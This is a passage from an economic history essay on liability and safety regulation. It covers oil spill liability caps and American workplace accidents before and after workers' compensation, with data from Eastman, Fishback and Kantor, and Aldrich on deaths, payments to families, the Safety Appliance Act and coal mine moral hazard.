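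Some owners tried to avoid the new liability, but the Oil & Gas Journal's *Decline listed for spills off the US* reports that reputable companies did not leave the American trade to poorly maintained "rustbuckets", as critics had feared they would. The average quality rating of tankers serving American waters rose slightly between early 1989 and early 1992. Proof of insurance probably helped by making it harder for an owner with no money to replace one who could pay.

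For a careful owner, the cap has the same effect as limited assets. At $1,200 per gross ton, a tanker of 100,000 tons would have a federal cap of $120 million, and any damage above that would fall on others unless state law or a finding of gross negligence applied. Under one Coast Guard rule, the crew of a single-hulled tanker must work out how much water will be beneath the keel before entering or leaving port, and the owner loses the protection of the cap if the crew does this improperly.

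An owner with several ships has to prove only that it can pay the highest liability limit of any one ship, according to Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. Inflation also erodes a cap fixed in dollars, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) raised the limits to reflect price increases since 2019.

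## Industrial accidents before workers' compensation

In the United States around 1900, injured workers could usually get damages only by proving that their employer was negligent, and the states employed few factory and mine inspectors. The period therefore shows how liability and rules perform when both are weak. It is unusually well documented because several states and private investigators counted the victims and asked what their families received.

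### The toll

In *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), the lawyer Crystal Eastman studied every fatal work accident from July 1906 to June 1907 in the coroner's files for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Her staff then looked for the families, witnesses and employers. They counted 526 deaths in a county with about 250,000 wage earners.

| Industry | Workers (approximate) | Deaths | Deaths per thousand workers |
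|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 70,000 | 195 | 2.8 |
| Railroads | 50,000 | 125 | 2.5 |
| Mines | 20,000 | 71 | 3.6 |
| All other work | 110,000 | 135 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **250,000** | **526** | **2.1** |

More than half of the dead were 30 or younger. Hospitals in the county took in at least 509 injured workers from April to June 1907. Eastman learned what happened to 294 of them, and 76 of those had a serious permanent injury, such as the loss of a leg, an arm or an eye. She estimated that accidents left about 500 people a year with such injuries.

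Immigrants often had the worst jobs. According to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*, accidents at the South Works steel plant killed or injured about a quarter of the immigrant workers every year from 1906 to 1910, twice the rate for English speakers.

Both managers and workers tended to blame accidents on carelessness. Eastman looked for evidence of who was responsible for 377 of the deaths. She attributed 29 per cent solely to employers or their managers and 27 per cent solely to the dead men or their fellow workers. She attributed the rest to both sides or to neither. She also thought that long hours and the speed of the work caused much of what people called carelessness.

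Mark Aldrich, a historian of workplace safety, compares American death rates with British ones.

| Deaths per thousand workers a year | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mines, 1890–94 | 2.52 (soft coal), 3.29 (hard coal) | 1.61 |
| Coal mines, 1900–04 | 3.53 (soft coal), 3.13 (hard coal) | 1.28 |
| Railroads, all workers, 1889 | 2.67 | 1.14 |
| Railroads, all workers, 1901 | 2.50 | 0.89 |

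He traces much of the gap to geography. American coal was cheap and close to the surface, so miners left pillars of it to hold up the roof and worked in separate rooms, where they blasted often and had little supervision. American railroads carried mostly freight over long distances with little traffic. They economised on track and signals, and their crews had to step between moving cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes.

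Aldrich also blames the law, arguing that American employers paid so little for accidents that they developed their methods without much regard for safety. The comparison with Britain is poor evidence for this claim. *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (1973), from the National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws, describes British employers' legal defences as even stronger than American ones, and an 1880 Act meant to weaken them as a failure in practice. British mines and railways were already much safer than American ones in the early 1890s, before Britain introduced compensation without fault in 1897.

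### The employer's duty and the three defences

Under the common law (the law judges make through their decisions), an employer had to take reasonable care to provide a safe workplace and safe tools, hire enough competent workers, warn of unusual dangers, and make and enforce safety rules. An injured worker had to prove that the employer had failed in one of these duties and that the failure had caused the injury. The witnesses were usually fellow workers, who were reluctant to testify against their employer.

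Even a negligent employer could avoid paying by using any of three defences.

Contributory negligence dates from an English case of 1809, Butterfield v. Forrester. Under this rule, a worker who was even 1 per cent to blame for an accident could recover nothing from the employer.

Assumption of risk barred claims for the ordinary dangers of a job, and for unusual dangers that the worker knew or should have known about. A steeplejack who tripped and fell from a steeple, for example, would probably have received nothing.

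The fellow-servant rule barred workers' claims against their employer for injuries caused by another employee's negligence ("servant" meant employee). It began with an 1837 English case about a butcher's boy who was hurt when an overloaded cart broke down. The leading American case was Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Rail Road, in 1842. Farwell was an engine driver whose train derailed because a switchman had set a switch wrongly. An employer normally has to pay when its employees negligently injure a stranger, but Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled that this did not apply to Farwell. Shaw reasoned that Farwell had agreed to do the job, that his pay presumably reflected its dangers, and that workers were better placed than their employer to prevent such accidents.

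Witt notes in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* that Shaw took little interest in how much control workers really had. Witt finds that the law partly reflected an older way of organising work, in which skilled men decided for themselves how to do their jobs, which was truer of a craftsman in 1842 than of a labourer under a crane in 1907. He therefore considers it incomplete to explain the rule as a subsidy from judges to new industries, as many historians have done.

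Legislatures slowly cut back employers' defences. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroads in 1855, and 26 states had passed employers' liability acts by 1907. Most of these acts limited the fellow-servant rule, often only for railroads, and a few limited the other defences too. But workers still had to prove negligence.

### The case for the defences

Richard Posner argued in 1972, and again with William Landes in 1987, that these harsh rules encouraged the right amount of safety. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) explains their reasoning and tests it against what victims were paid.

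The argument begins with the accident model, in which negligence combined with the defence of contributory negligence leads both sides to take proper care. If both were careless, the court leaves the loss with the injured party, which saves the expense of dividing it.

The argument for assumption of risk is that workers who know a job is dangerous will demand extra pay, which they can spend on accident insurance. The fellow-servant rule, in this account, gives workers a reason to report a dangerous colleague, since they cannot collect damages from their employer if that colleague injures them. A miner is more likely than the mine's owner to know that the man in the next room props his roof badly.

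The theory depends on negligent employers having to pay for the harm they cause. It also assumes that workers know the risks and can complain about a colleague or foreman without losing their jobs. Posner and other legal scholars supported the theory with court decisions from the period, but few claims reached court. In Minnesota in 1909–10, families and employers settled 89 per cent of fatal cases out of court. Fishback and Kantor therefore turned to surveys that state commissions made before states reformed the law, which tried to cover every victim in an area, not just those who sued.

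### What families received

A family that sued took a large risk. Adam Rogalas (Eastman changed the workers' names) was a Pittsburgh labourer who earned $1.60 a day. In October 1906, an upper floor loaded with bags of grain collapsed and killed him. A building inspector testified that the floor's supports were obviously inadequate. His widow said the company's claim agent offered her $400. She refused and sued for $20,000.

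Mrs Rogalas had four children and gave birth to a fifth six months after the accident. While she waited for the trial, she took in washing, begged at her church and received $6 worth of groceries a month from the city. Her lawyer occasionally advanced her $10. The case came to trial at the end of the year, and the judge told the jury to find for the company. Other families waited up to four years for a final decision.

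Fishback and Kantor collected the payments for fatal accidents from seven studies. Their averages include the families that received nothing.

| Sample | Families | Paid nothing | Average payment, in years of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1909–10 | 45 | 22.2% | 1.12 |
| Allegheny County, 1906–07 | 165 | 26.1% | 0.47 |
| A Virginia coal company, 1916–18 | 44 | 29.4% | 0.41 |
| Erie County, New York, 1907–08 | 60 | 35.0% | 0.69 |
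| Manhattan, before 1910 | 48 | 37.5% | 0.78 |
| Pennsylvania, 1914 | 128 | 53.1% | 0.34 |
| Illinois, before 1911 | 274 | 60.9% | 0.58 |
| **Weighted average, with one more New York sample** | | **44.5%** | **0.56** |

A few large awards raise these averages. In the 1914 Pennsylvania sample, 80 per cent of families received less than half a year's earnings, and for two-thirds the expenses of the accident exceeded everything the employer paid. About 9 per cent of the families in Minnesota received more than four years' earnings, but fewer than 1 per cent did in three other samples.

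The Allegheny County figures also include money that the law did not require. Andrew Carnegie had given $4 million for a relief fund, which paid the widow of a Carnegie Steel worker $500 plus $100 for each child under 16. Eastman looked separately at 121 families of married men who had not worked for Carnegie Steel or for two relatively generous companies, and found that 82 had received nothing beyond funeral expenses.

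Some families that received nothing may have had no valid claim because the employer was not negligent. In surveys of accident causes from the period, investigators blamed the employer for between 0.2 and 47.8 per cent of accidents. The range is so wide that it probably reflects different ways of assigning blame as well as different workplaces, but even the highest figure would leave more than half of the victims without a claim. The share of unpaid families is therefore weaker evidence against the liability system than the small size of most payments.

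### The price of a death

Fishback and Kantor put the present value of a dead worker's lost wages at ten to twenty times his annual earnings. An average payment of 0.56 of a year's earnings was therefore about 3 to 6 per cent of the loss, not counting grief or pain. Eastman estimated an average loss of $14,271 for 193 married men by multiplying each man's yearly income by his life expectancy and subtracting $300 a year for his own keep. The more generous Pittsburgh employers paid about $500.

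Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 until a federal law of 1908 restricted employers' legal defences. Employers also paid lawyers and insurers, so a death cost them somewhat more than the family received. But much of that extra cost came from resisting claims, and a company could reduce it by resisting them more effectively.

Under a negligence rule, an employer's incentive to take care depended partly on how much more it paid when it had been careless. James Croyle found that employers in the Minnesota cases paid $1,104 more for a death when the state's investigators considered them negligent. Average yearly earnings outside farming were about $630 in 1910, so the extra payment was roughly 9 to 18 per cent of the lost wages. At the Stonega coal company in Virginia, the median payment for a death was only about $200 higher when the company's own lawyers thought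 it might be liable.

In the accident model, Firm B obeys a negligence standard only if it expects to pay at least a quarter of the harm when it doesn't. By that measure, even Minnesota's employers, who paid the most on average, had too little reason to take proper care. The estimates come from small samples, and the investigators may have judged negligence differently than a jury would have. But the extra payments are so far below the loss that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

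State law also capped some awards. Minnesota limited awards for a death to $5,000, which was about eight times average yearly earnings and less than the low end of the estimated loss. In most of the other states sampled, the caps made no difference because payments rarely came near them.

The law influenced payments. Stonega paid something to all 52 of the injured workers to whom its lawyers thought it might be liable, but to only some of the others. Fishback and Kantor conclude that the common law mainly determined whether a worker could credibly threaten to sue, meaning that the expected award was larger than the cost of going to court.

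Employers sometimes paid injured workers even when there was no threat of a lawsuit. In Michigan between 1897 and 1903, about 32 per cent of injured workers who missed five days of work or less received some pay, close to the 36 per cent for all injured workers. Five days' wages were too little to sue over. Fishback and Kantor suggest that some firms used these payments to keep experienced workers and reduce turnover.

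Voluntary payments make an accident more expensive for the firm, but the firm chooses how much to pay and can stop when business is bad. Eastman also thought competition limited these payments, since few employers could afford a large expense that their rivals avoided.

### Whether wages already covered the risk

If dangerous jobs paid enough extra, employers might already have been paying for accidents in advance. Suppose a job adds 2 in 1,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death, and his death would cost his family $10,000, so the extra expected loss is $20 a year. If the employer has to pay $20 more a year to fill the job, it bears that whole loss. It would also gain by installing a guard that cost $15 a year and removed the danger, provided it could then pay $20 less.

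Fishback and Kantor found signs of wage premiums for dangerous work. Among men in Kansas in 1884–87, higher wages in more dangerous industries offset about 63 per cent of the extra expected loss of income. The figure was 38 per cent in Maine in 1890 and 220 per cent in a California sample. Coal miners earned about 14 per cent more for working underground than for similarly skilled work on the surface. On the railroads, wage differences between 1892 and 1909 implied a value for a worker's life roughly equal to the present value of his lifetime earnings. But Fishback and Kantor found no premium for women in Indianapolis in 1892 or for children in New Jersey in 1903, possibly because the risks those groups faced were smaller and varied less.

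These results weaken any claim that employers paid nothing for the risks their workers took. They also make industrial accidents a less pure case of an externality than railway sparks. Unlike the farmer, the brakeman had a contract with the railway, and the two parties could in principle bargain over safety as easily as over pay.

Most of these studies, however, compare industries or types of job, so they measure the premium for a dangerous occupation rather than for one employer's dangerous practices. If every steel mill has to pay an extra $20 because steelwork is known to be dangerous, a mill that installs guards saves the $20 only if applicants learn that it is safer than other mills. A newly arrived immigrant was unlikely to know that. The premium might still have kept the industry from growing too large, by raising the cost of steel, while giving each mill little reason to take more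 care. It would then have worked like the flat tax on the two railway lines, which was the same whether or not an engine had a spark arrester.

Workers rarely used collective bargaining to demand safer conditions. The Roots of Progress' *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, which draws on Aldrich's history *Safety First*, reports that only 11 of more than 50,000 strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety. Coal miners struck against safety measures at least six times, including once over the right to smoke in the mine at lunch. Workers may have thought their wages already covered the danger, or they may have underestimated it, and the strike records don't show which.

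Part of the loss also fell on people who had no say in the worker's wage. Mrs Rogalas's sister, her church and the city's poor fund helped support the family after the accident. Eastman also counted the children who left school early to earn money. If a worker took a risky job for extra pay and did not insure himself, relatives, charities and taxpayers bore some of the cost of an accident, and that part was fully an externality.

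### Factory and mine laws

States began to regulate workplace safety directly soon after the Civil War. Pennsylvania passed a law for its hard-coal mines in 1869, and the soft-coal states followed between 1872 and 1912. Massachusetts appointed factory inspectors in 1879. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2006) studied how these laws spread, who influenced them and how well the states enforced them.

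Enforcement was mostly weak. According to The Roots of Progress, states typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand shops. Eastman quotes a report by Florence Kelley, a former chief factory inspector of Illinois, on the five inspectors who covered the Pittsburgh district. One of them was responsible for several steel towns but had lived 113 miles away for years. In a cork factory, Kelley saw a boy with a bandaged hand working at the same poorly guarded saw that had injured him. The inspector with her was checking only the children's work certificates.

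The state did not know how many people had died. Pennsylvania's factory inspector reported 295 fatal accidents in industrial establishments across the state in 1907. Eastman found 260 in Allegheny County alone for a 12-month period that included six months of 1907.

In March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. Many survivors reported that a door to the stairs had been locked, which was illegal. The building had only two staircases because an official had accepted a fire escape in place of a third. The builders had then ended the fire escape at the second floor. The city's buildings department had 47 inspectors for 50,000 buildings. New York passed strict fire laws after the disaster, but a newspaper editorial in 1916 counted 3,711 violations of the new stairway rules. Owners had corrected 246 of them, and officials had begun two prosecutions.

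When mining officials did prosecute, they usually prosecuted miners. In Pennsylvania between 1908 and 1911, 392 of 489 cases were against mine workers and only 27 against superintendents. In West Virginia in 1910, miners were the defendants in 159 of 163 cases. Ohio collected a total of $400 in fines in 1911 under a mining law that people had described as strict.

Large coal companies helped to bring this about. Big operators dominated the committee that produced Colorado's revised mining law of 1913, which largely wrote their existing practices into law. In West Virginia, operators arranged for a mine owner, John Laing, to be appointed chief mine inspector in 1908. Some rules required miners to do what their employers had failed to make them do, such as cutting under the coal before blasting it, which was safer but much harder work.

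Fishback also compared the coal states statistically between 1902 and 1930. An increase of about 36 workers in the average size of a state's mines was associated with 64 cents less inspection spending per worker, in 1967 dollars, when many states spent only $1 or $2. Large mines may simply have been cheaper to inspect per worker. But states with larger mines also tended to have fewer safety rules, though that result is statistically weaker. The companies' lobbying is also well documented.

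In manufacturing, by contrast, states with larger factories appointed inspectors earlier, which does not fit the idea that big manufacturers blocked regulation. Reformers may have imposed the laws on them, or the big firms may have welcomed rules that cost their smaller competitors more. Fishback's data cannot separate the two explanations. He suggests that coal companies resisted more effectively than manufacturers because they already had strong associations and the laws concerned only their industry.

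The mine laws were weak but had some effect. Fishback and Aldrich each found that larger inspection budgets were associated with lower accident rates in mines. Of the individual mining rules that Fishback tested, three had a clear effect on deaths. They required foremen to visit workplaces more often, required miners to use safer explosives, and forbade miners to ride on coal cars. Studies of factory inspection budgets found no clear effect.

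In Washington State, a 1903 law treated an employer as negligent if it broke the safety rules, but also let it obtain a certificate that its workplace was safe. Some lower courts then ruled that workers in certified mines had assumed the risk, so passing inspection protected the employer from liability. The state's supreme court rejected this and held that a missing safeguard was negligence with or without a certificate. In 1905, employers persuaded the legislature to change the law to require only a "reasonable" safeguard instead of a "proper" one.

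The Roots of Progress quotes Aldrich's finding that it was almost impossible to write laws specific enough to enforce but flexible enough for many kinds of factory, and that new technology soon made many of them obsolete. Kelley thought Pennsylvania's statute was so vague that a zealous inspector could have done a great deal with it and a lazy one could do nothing. Aldrich thinks Europe's strict rules on machine guards had the opposite fault, because they led employers to focus on complying instead of preventing injuries.

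Eastman drew the line between rules and prices in a similar place. She thought the law could require railings and machine guards and could shorten the working day, if inspectors were competent and penalties certain. But it could not easily specify how often a mill should inspect its chains, when a railroad should retire a worn car, or how fast a crew should work. For those decisions she wanted "a uniform and unescapable penalty" for every death and injury, whatever the skill of the lawyers or the sympathies of the jury. She expected employers to respond to this price on accidents because they already watched their other costs closely.

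### The Safety Appliance Act

The most successful safety rule of the period was a design mandate. To join two freight cars, a brakeman had to step between them while they were moving. To stop a train, he walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. By about 1887, Ely Janney had developed an automatic coupler and George Westinghouse had adapted his air brake for long freight trains. In 1889–90 the new Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics, which showed how many men the old methods killed. Congress made the new equipment compulsory in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. Aldrich calls it the first federal law intended mainly to make work safer.

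| Deaths per thousand trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| United States, falls from cars and blows from overhead obstacles | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| United States, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Britain, coupling cars | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

American deaths from coupling fell by 55 per cent in 12 years, almost to the British rate. The equipment very probably caused most of this fall, since it removed much of the need to step between the cars. Deaths from causes other than these two rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand over the same years, so a general improvement in safety cannot explain the fall.

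The Act's share of the credit is harder to determine. Railroads had begun to install the equipment after 1888 because it also made them more productive. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths had happened by 1895, only two years after Congress acted. According to Aldrich, the statistics and the law sped up a change already under way. The figures fit his account, but they don't show how long the remaining railroads would have taken without a mandate.

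The Act also avoided most of the problems that weakened the factory laws. One device suited nearly every freight car, inspectors could easily see whether a car had it, and the gain in productivity repaid part of the cost. Liability would have handled couplers badly because an automatic coupler works properly only if the next car has a compatible one, and railroads constantly hauled each other's cars. Even a company that fully compensated every injured brakeman could not have made coupling safe by changing only its own cars, so a common standard would have been useful even if the courts had worked well.

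The results impressed trainmen's unions, which campaigned for similar laws. After 1900 Congress passed a series of detailed rules for locomotives and freight cars. Aldrich judges that most of them helped only a little because they dealt with minor risks.

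## What changed when employers had to pay for injuries

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states replaced most negligence suits over work accidents with workers' compensation. Employers owed a payment set by a fixed schedule for nearly every injury at work, regardless of who caused it, and injured workers gave up the right to sue. Most employers bought insurance against these payments, and their premiums depended partly on their own accident records. The payments came close to the uniform penalty Eastman had wanted, but they were much smaller than the losses she had counted. Germany had adopted a similar system in 1884 and Britain in 1897.

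Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, describe the new laws as a kind of contract between employers and workers, settled before any accident happens. The two sides could not have made this contract themselves, because courts refused to enforce agreements in which workers gave up future negligence claims, and 28 states had passed laws against them. An employer could offer benefits after an injury in exchange for a waiver, but a worker with a strong case could refuse and sue, while workers with weak cases took the money.

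Employers also had reason to want a change, because legislatures were cutting back their legal defences and their liability insurers passed on only 25 to 40 per cent of premiums to injured workers. After a New York court struck down the state's compulsory law in 1911, most states let employers choose between the new system and the old one, but employers that kept the old one lost all three of their traditional defences.

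### New Jersey's schedule

Most states modelled their death benefits on New Jersey's 1911 law. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives the example of a married man with two children. If he died at work, his family received 45 per cent of his weekly wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 a week and a maximum of $10, plus $100 for the funeral. The weekly payments had to total between $1,500 and $3,000. The family of a man on the national average wage of $14.83 therefore received $6.67 a week for nearly six years. At 5 per cent interest, the benefits were worth $1,840, or about two and a half years' earnings. New York, Washington and three other states started with benefits worth more than five years' earnings, while Georgia, Vermont and Virginia offered about two.

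Injured workers received up to two-thirds of their wages after a waiting period of three days to two weeks off work. They received more for a lost hand than for a broken leg. In a typical year, about 2 of every 1,000 manufacturing workers died in accidents, 10 suffered a permanent injury such as the loss of a finger or an eye, and 120 had a temporary injury that lasted longer than the waiting period. At those injury rates, New Jersey's schedule of benefits cost an average of $8.81 per worker a year, or 1.19 per cent of earnings. Insurers' overheads would have raised the premium to nearly $15.

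The new law replaced full damages for a few victims with partial payment for almost all of them. Fishback and Kantor used several records to find out which law cost employers more.

| Evidence | Old system | Workers' compensation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin employers, 1906 and 1913, per $100 of payroll | $0.245 | $0.82 | 3.35 |
| Stonega coal company, Virginia, 1916–18 and 1919–23, per $100 of payroll | $0.97 | $1.70 | about 1.7 |
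| New York workers' lost wages, 1907 accidents and 1914 law | | | 1.75 to 2.5 |

The higher New York figure allows for accidents that nobody reported under the old system. Workers had also paid part of their awards to lawyers. Net of those fees, the average payment may have risen to four times its old level, which makes the overall range 1.7 to 4 times. Some of the evidence is thin, especially for minor injuries, but the rise in payments for deaths is clear. In 1915 only 2.9 per cent of bereaved families in an Ohio survey and 9.4 per cent in Connecticut received nothing, compared with almost half in the earlier samples.

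The gains went mainly to families who would have had trouble winning in court. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Framing the Issues*, describe the case of Jim Hurd, a Virginia miner killed by falling slate in 1916. The roof had fallen in an entryway that his employer, Stonega, was responsible for, so the company's lawyers thought they might lose. Hurd's brother asked for $8,000, and the company settled for $2,500. If Hurd had died in 1919, after Virginia changed its law, his family would have received $100 and at most $10 a week for 300 weeks, worth about $2,700. Under the old law, when Stonega's lawyers expected to win, families often received nothing, or one or two hundred dollars. Under the new law, these families had the same claim as those with strong cases.

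Even the new payments were well below the harm. A worker's death cost his family ten to twenty years' earnings, so New Jersey's benefit covered roughly 12 to 25 per cent of the loss, compared with 3 to 6 per cent under the old system. In the accident model, an increase of this size still greatly reduces the total cost to society. If Firm B expected to pay 20 per cent of the harm from an accident instead of 5 per cent, it would raise its spending on care from 2.1 to 5.3, and the total cost would fall from 64.7 to 36.6. The lowest possible total is 27.

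### From higher costs to safer machines

Insurers set a base rate for each industry and adjusted it for the benefits in each state. They then adjusted individual firms' premiums based on inspections and, to some extent, the firms' own past losses (experience rating). Large companies often paid claims themselves instead of buying insurance, so they kept all the savings from preventing accidents.

The Roots of Progress describes how employers began preventing injuries once they had to pay for them. A death that had cost a company hundreds of dollars now cost a few thousand, and some firms' insurance premiums rose as much as fivefold. Since compensation no longer depended on fault, companies gained less by fighting claims and more by preventing injuries. Many set up safety departments staffed by engineers, who put guards around gears and belts and invented locks that kept a machine from starting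 without its guard. They also redesigned power levers so that bumping into one turned the machine off instead of on.

Some improvements spread beyond the companies that paid for them. Ford's engineers made tools safer and shared the blueprints with the toolmakers. As more buyers asked for safety features, manufacturers began to fit guards as standard, and eventually factories could not buy machines without them. In 1913, companies founded the National Safety Council to pool what they learned.

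Insurers also had a financial reason to prevent accidents, and only the largest manufacturers saw as many factories as they did. They inspected workplaces, published safety advice and gave discounts for particular precautions. Their inspectors compared each coal mine with an "ideal" mine. Stonega responded by training its miners in safety and organising first-aid teams, which lowered its premiums.

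Better accident records led to changes that machine guards could not achieve. One steel company found that workers with less than 30 days' experience had an accident rate twelve times the company average, which made a strong case for training new workers. Safety engineers also had to persuade experienced workers to use the new equipment, because many disliked being told how to do their jobs.

### What happened to death rates

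Historians have good evidence that companies did more about safety, but the evidence on whether compensation laws saved lives is mixed. The economists James Chelius, David Buffum and Price Fishback tested the laws' effects on deaths and accidents by comparing states that changed their laws at different times. Fishback and Kantor summarise the results.

| Study | What it measured | After employers' liability laws | After workers' compensation |
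|---|---|---|---|
| Chelius (1976) | Machinery deaths, 26 states, 1900–40 | Lower | Lower |
| Buffum (1992) | The same deaths, with more controls | | Lower, but possibly no effect |
| Buffum (1992) | Railroad accidents | Lower, after a federal law | |
| Fishback (1992) | Coal mine deaths, 23 states, 1903–30 | 20% higher | 28% higher |
| Buffum (1992) | Coal mine deaths, similar data | 25% higher | 19% higher |

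Employers' liability laws also made accidents more expensive for employers, by weakening their defences.

Chelius counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles because death certificates recorded them consistently, and 87 per cent of them happened in workplaces. He divided these deaths by each state's labour force and compared the resulting rate with the national one, allowing for state safety regulations. But the labour force is a poor measure of how many hours people spent near dangerous machines, so a state whose factories mechanised quickly could look more dangerous for that reason alone.

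Buffum reproduced Chelius's result when he used the same method with his own control variables. With a different method, he found a smaller fall in deaths and could not rule out that compensation laws had no effect. When he used the states' own reports of industrial deaths, he found an increase, but Fishback and Kantor think that mostly reflects better reporting.

The coal data are more reliable than Chelius's because federal agencies counted deaths and working time specifically for mines. Fishback allowed for state mining rules, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and how many days the mines were open. A 20 per cent rise in the death rate meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Better reporting could explain some of the increase, though mine deaths are hard to hide.

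### Why more coal miners died

Fishback and Kantor attribute the increase to how miners worked. Coal loaders and pick miners were paid by the ton, and many worked in separate rooms far from any supervisor. A miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost time he could have spent loading coal. Under the old law, if he skipped the prop and the roof fell on him, he would probably get nothing because he had been careless. Workers' compensation would pay him anyway, so hurrying became less of a financial risk.

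This is moral hazard, the same problem that arises when full insurance makes a firm less careful. It could increase deaths, even though a dead miner cannot collect benefits, because only one in every 50 to 100 accidents was fatal. A miner who hurried could reasonably expect an accident to leave him with bruises or a broken leg.

Mine employers found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to prevent them. They could have hired more supervisors, but this was expensive because a mine foreman needed a whole day to walk to 60 miners, while a factory foreman might check on 60 workers in two hours. A machine guard in a factory also keeps protecting workers after the foreman leaves, but a mine roof changes as the miner digs.

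Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings and had better insurance than before. That depends on how well the miners judged the risk. More supervision may also have been worth its cost, even if employers didn't provide it. If preventing a death cost $5,000, an employer that owed the family $2,500 would save money by paying the benefit, even though the family lost about $7,500 to $15,000 in future wages. With benefits this low, we can't infer from employers' choices whether supervision was worthwhile. Fishback's other work suggests it sometimes was, since rules that made foremen visit miners more often were among the few mining laws that clearly reduced deaths.

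### Was the price better than rules?

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, sees this history as a classic example of putting a price on harm and letting businesses find the best way to reduce it. He thinks the outcome was better than any he can imagine from detailed laws or regulators. He cites large falls in injury rates from Aldrich's history. Injuries per million hours worked fell from 80.8 in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939 in steel, from 97.0 in 1909 to 4.3 in 1939 in cement, and from 43.2 in 1912 to 1.9 in 1937 at the chemical company DuPont.

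Compensation laws cannot explain all of this. Aldrich puts the steel industry's injury rate at 44.1 for 1910–13. If that figure is comparable with the one for 1907, the rate had already fallen by almost half before workers' compensation began in 1916 in Pennsylvania, the centre of the industry. Some companies may have acted because they expected the new laws. Others, including US Steel and DuPont, started safety programmes early, and Crawford suggests that large companies had the most to lose from bad publicity.

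Factories were also changing in ways that had little to do with liability. Electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had caught workers' arms and clothing, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were inexperienced. Aldrich estimates that, after allowing for lower turnover and shorter hours, safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year from 1926 to 1945, or by about half in total. This estimate is good evidence that safety work reduced injuries, but it doesn't show how much of that work would have happened without the laws.

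The national death rate also kept falling long after the laws passed. The American Prospect's *How America Let Its Workers Compensation System Fail* (2026) cites an official estimate of 61 job deaths per 100,000 workers in 1912. Econlib's *Job Safety* gives rates of 37 in 1933, 18 in 1970 and less than 4 since 1997. It argues that people demand safer jobs as they become richer. American incomes roughly tripled between 1933 and 1970. Many people also moved from farms, mines and factories into shops and offices, which would have lowered the average death rate even if no job had become safer.

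Small firms provide a check on Crawford's argument because they faced the new costs but gained little incentive to prevent accidents. According to Aldrich, they paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident record, and the laws did little to make them safer. This supports the idea that charging firms for injuries improved safety where the charge depended on their accident record.

Insurers had a practical reason for charging small firms a flat rate, since they could not judge from a few years of records how dangerous such a firm was. At average manufacturing rates, a workshop with 20 workers would have one death every 25 years, or one every 12 or 13 years if it was twice as dangerous. Insurers later based premiums partly on a firm's record and gave discounts for specific safety measures, and these discounts worked rather like rules.

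### Who paid for the benefits

Workers paid for some of their own compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years and found that compensation laws reduced hourly earnings by about 2.2 per cent in coal mining and 1.6 per cent in lumber. Coal miners' pay fell by 1.72 cents for every extra cent of expected benefits, which was enough to cover the insurers' overheads as well. Unionised building workers saw no measurable fall in pay. In one version of the analysis, non-union coal miners lost 2.68 cents for each cent of expected benefits, while union miners lost 0.44.

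Many workers still gained, because they had found it hard to insure themselves. Aetna, a large insurer, limited some coal miners to $250 of cover for accidental death but let doctors buy $10,000. Families had to rely on savings instead, and they saved less once they had workers' compensation.

An employer that cuts wages to cover the cost of benefits still has a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a New Jersey factory cut pay by $8.81 per worker, the average cost of benefits. It would keep that saving whether or not anyone was hurt, but if it paid its own claims, each death it prevented would save it another $1,840. Because of the wage cut, however, running a dangerous factory would cost no more in total than before. Workers' compensation could therefore encourage more care without doing much to limit the amount of dangerous activity.

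### The rules that lost the comparison

Crawford acknowledges that the safety rules of the period were ineffective, partly because juries of fellow businessmen often acquitted manufacturers. Workers' compensation did better than these rules, but that is little evidence of how it would compare with effective rules.

The Safety Appliance Act suggests that a well-chosen mandate could work very well, even when accidents cost employers little. But writing a mandate for every dangerous step in every factory would have been hard. The history supports a narrower version of Crawford's claim, that a price can lead to many small improvements that legislators would miss, especially when employers control the machines and pay for the accidents.

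Workers' compensation also depended on a good deal of regulation. The state set the payments for injuries, usually required employers to insure or prove they could pay, and in many places appointed a commission to settle disputes. In Ohio and Connecticut, which had such commissions, families received on average almost exactly what the law required. Fishback and Kantor warn that payments may have followed the law less closely in states that left disputes to the courts.

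### Later American evidence

*Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) provides the best evidence that making employers pay for injuries still saved lives later in the century. Moore and Viscusi combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on job deaths and estimated that death rates would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a compensation system by then, so they had to infer this from differences in benefits rather than from places without one.

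By contrast, most modern studies find that non-fatal injury rates rise when benefits become more generous. Higher benefits give workers more reason to report an injury, and a minor injury is easier to exaggerate or invent than a serious one. A death also costs the employer much more and gives the worker no benefit. Deaths are therefore probably a better guide to workplace safety.

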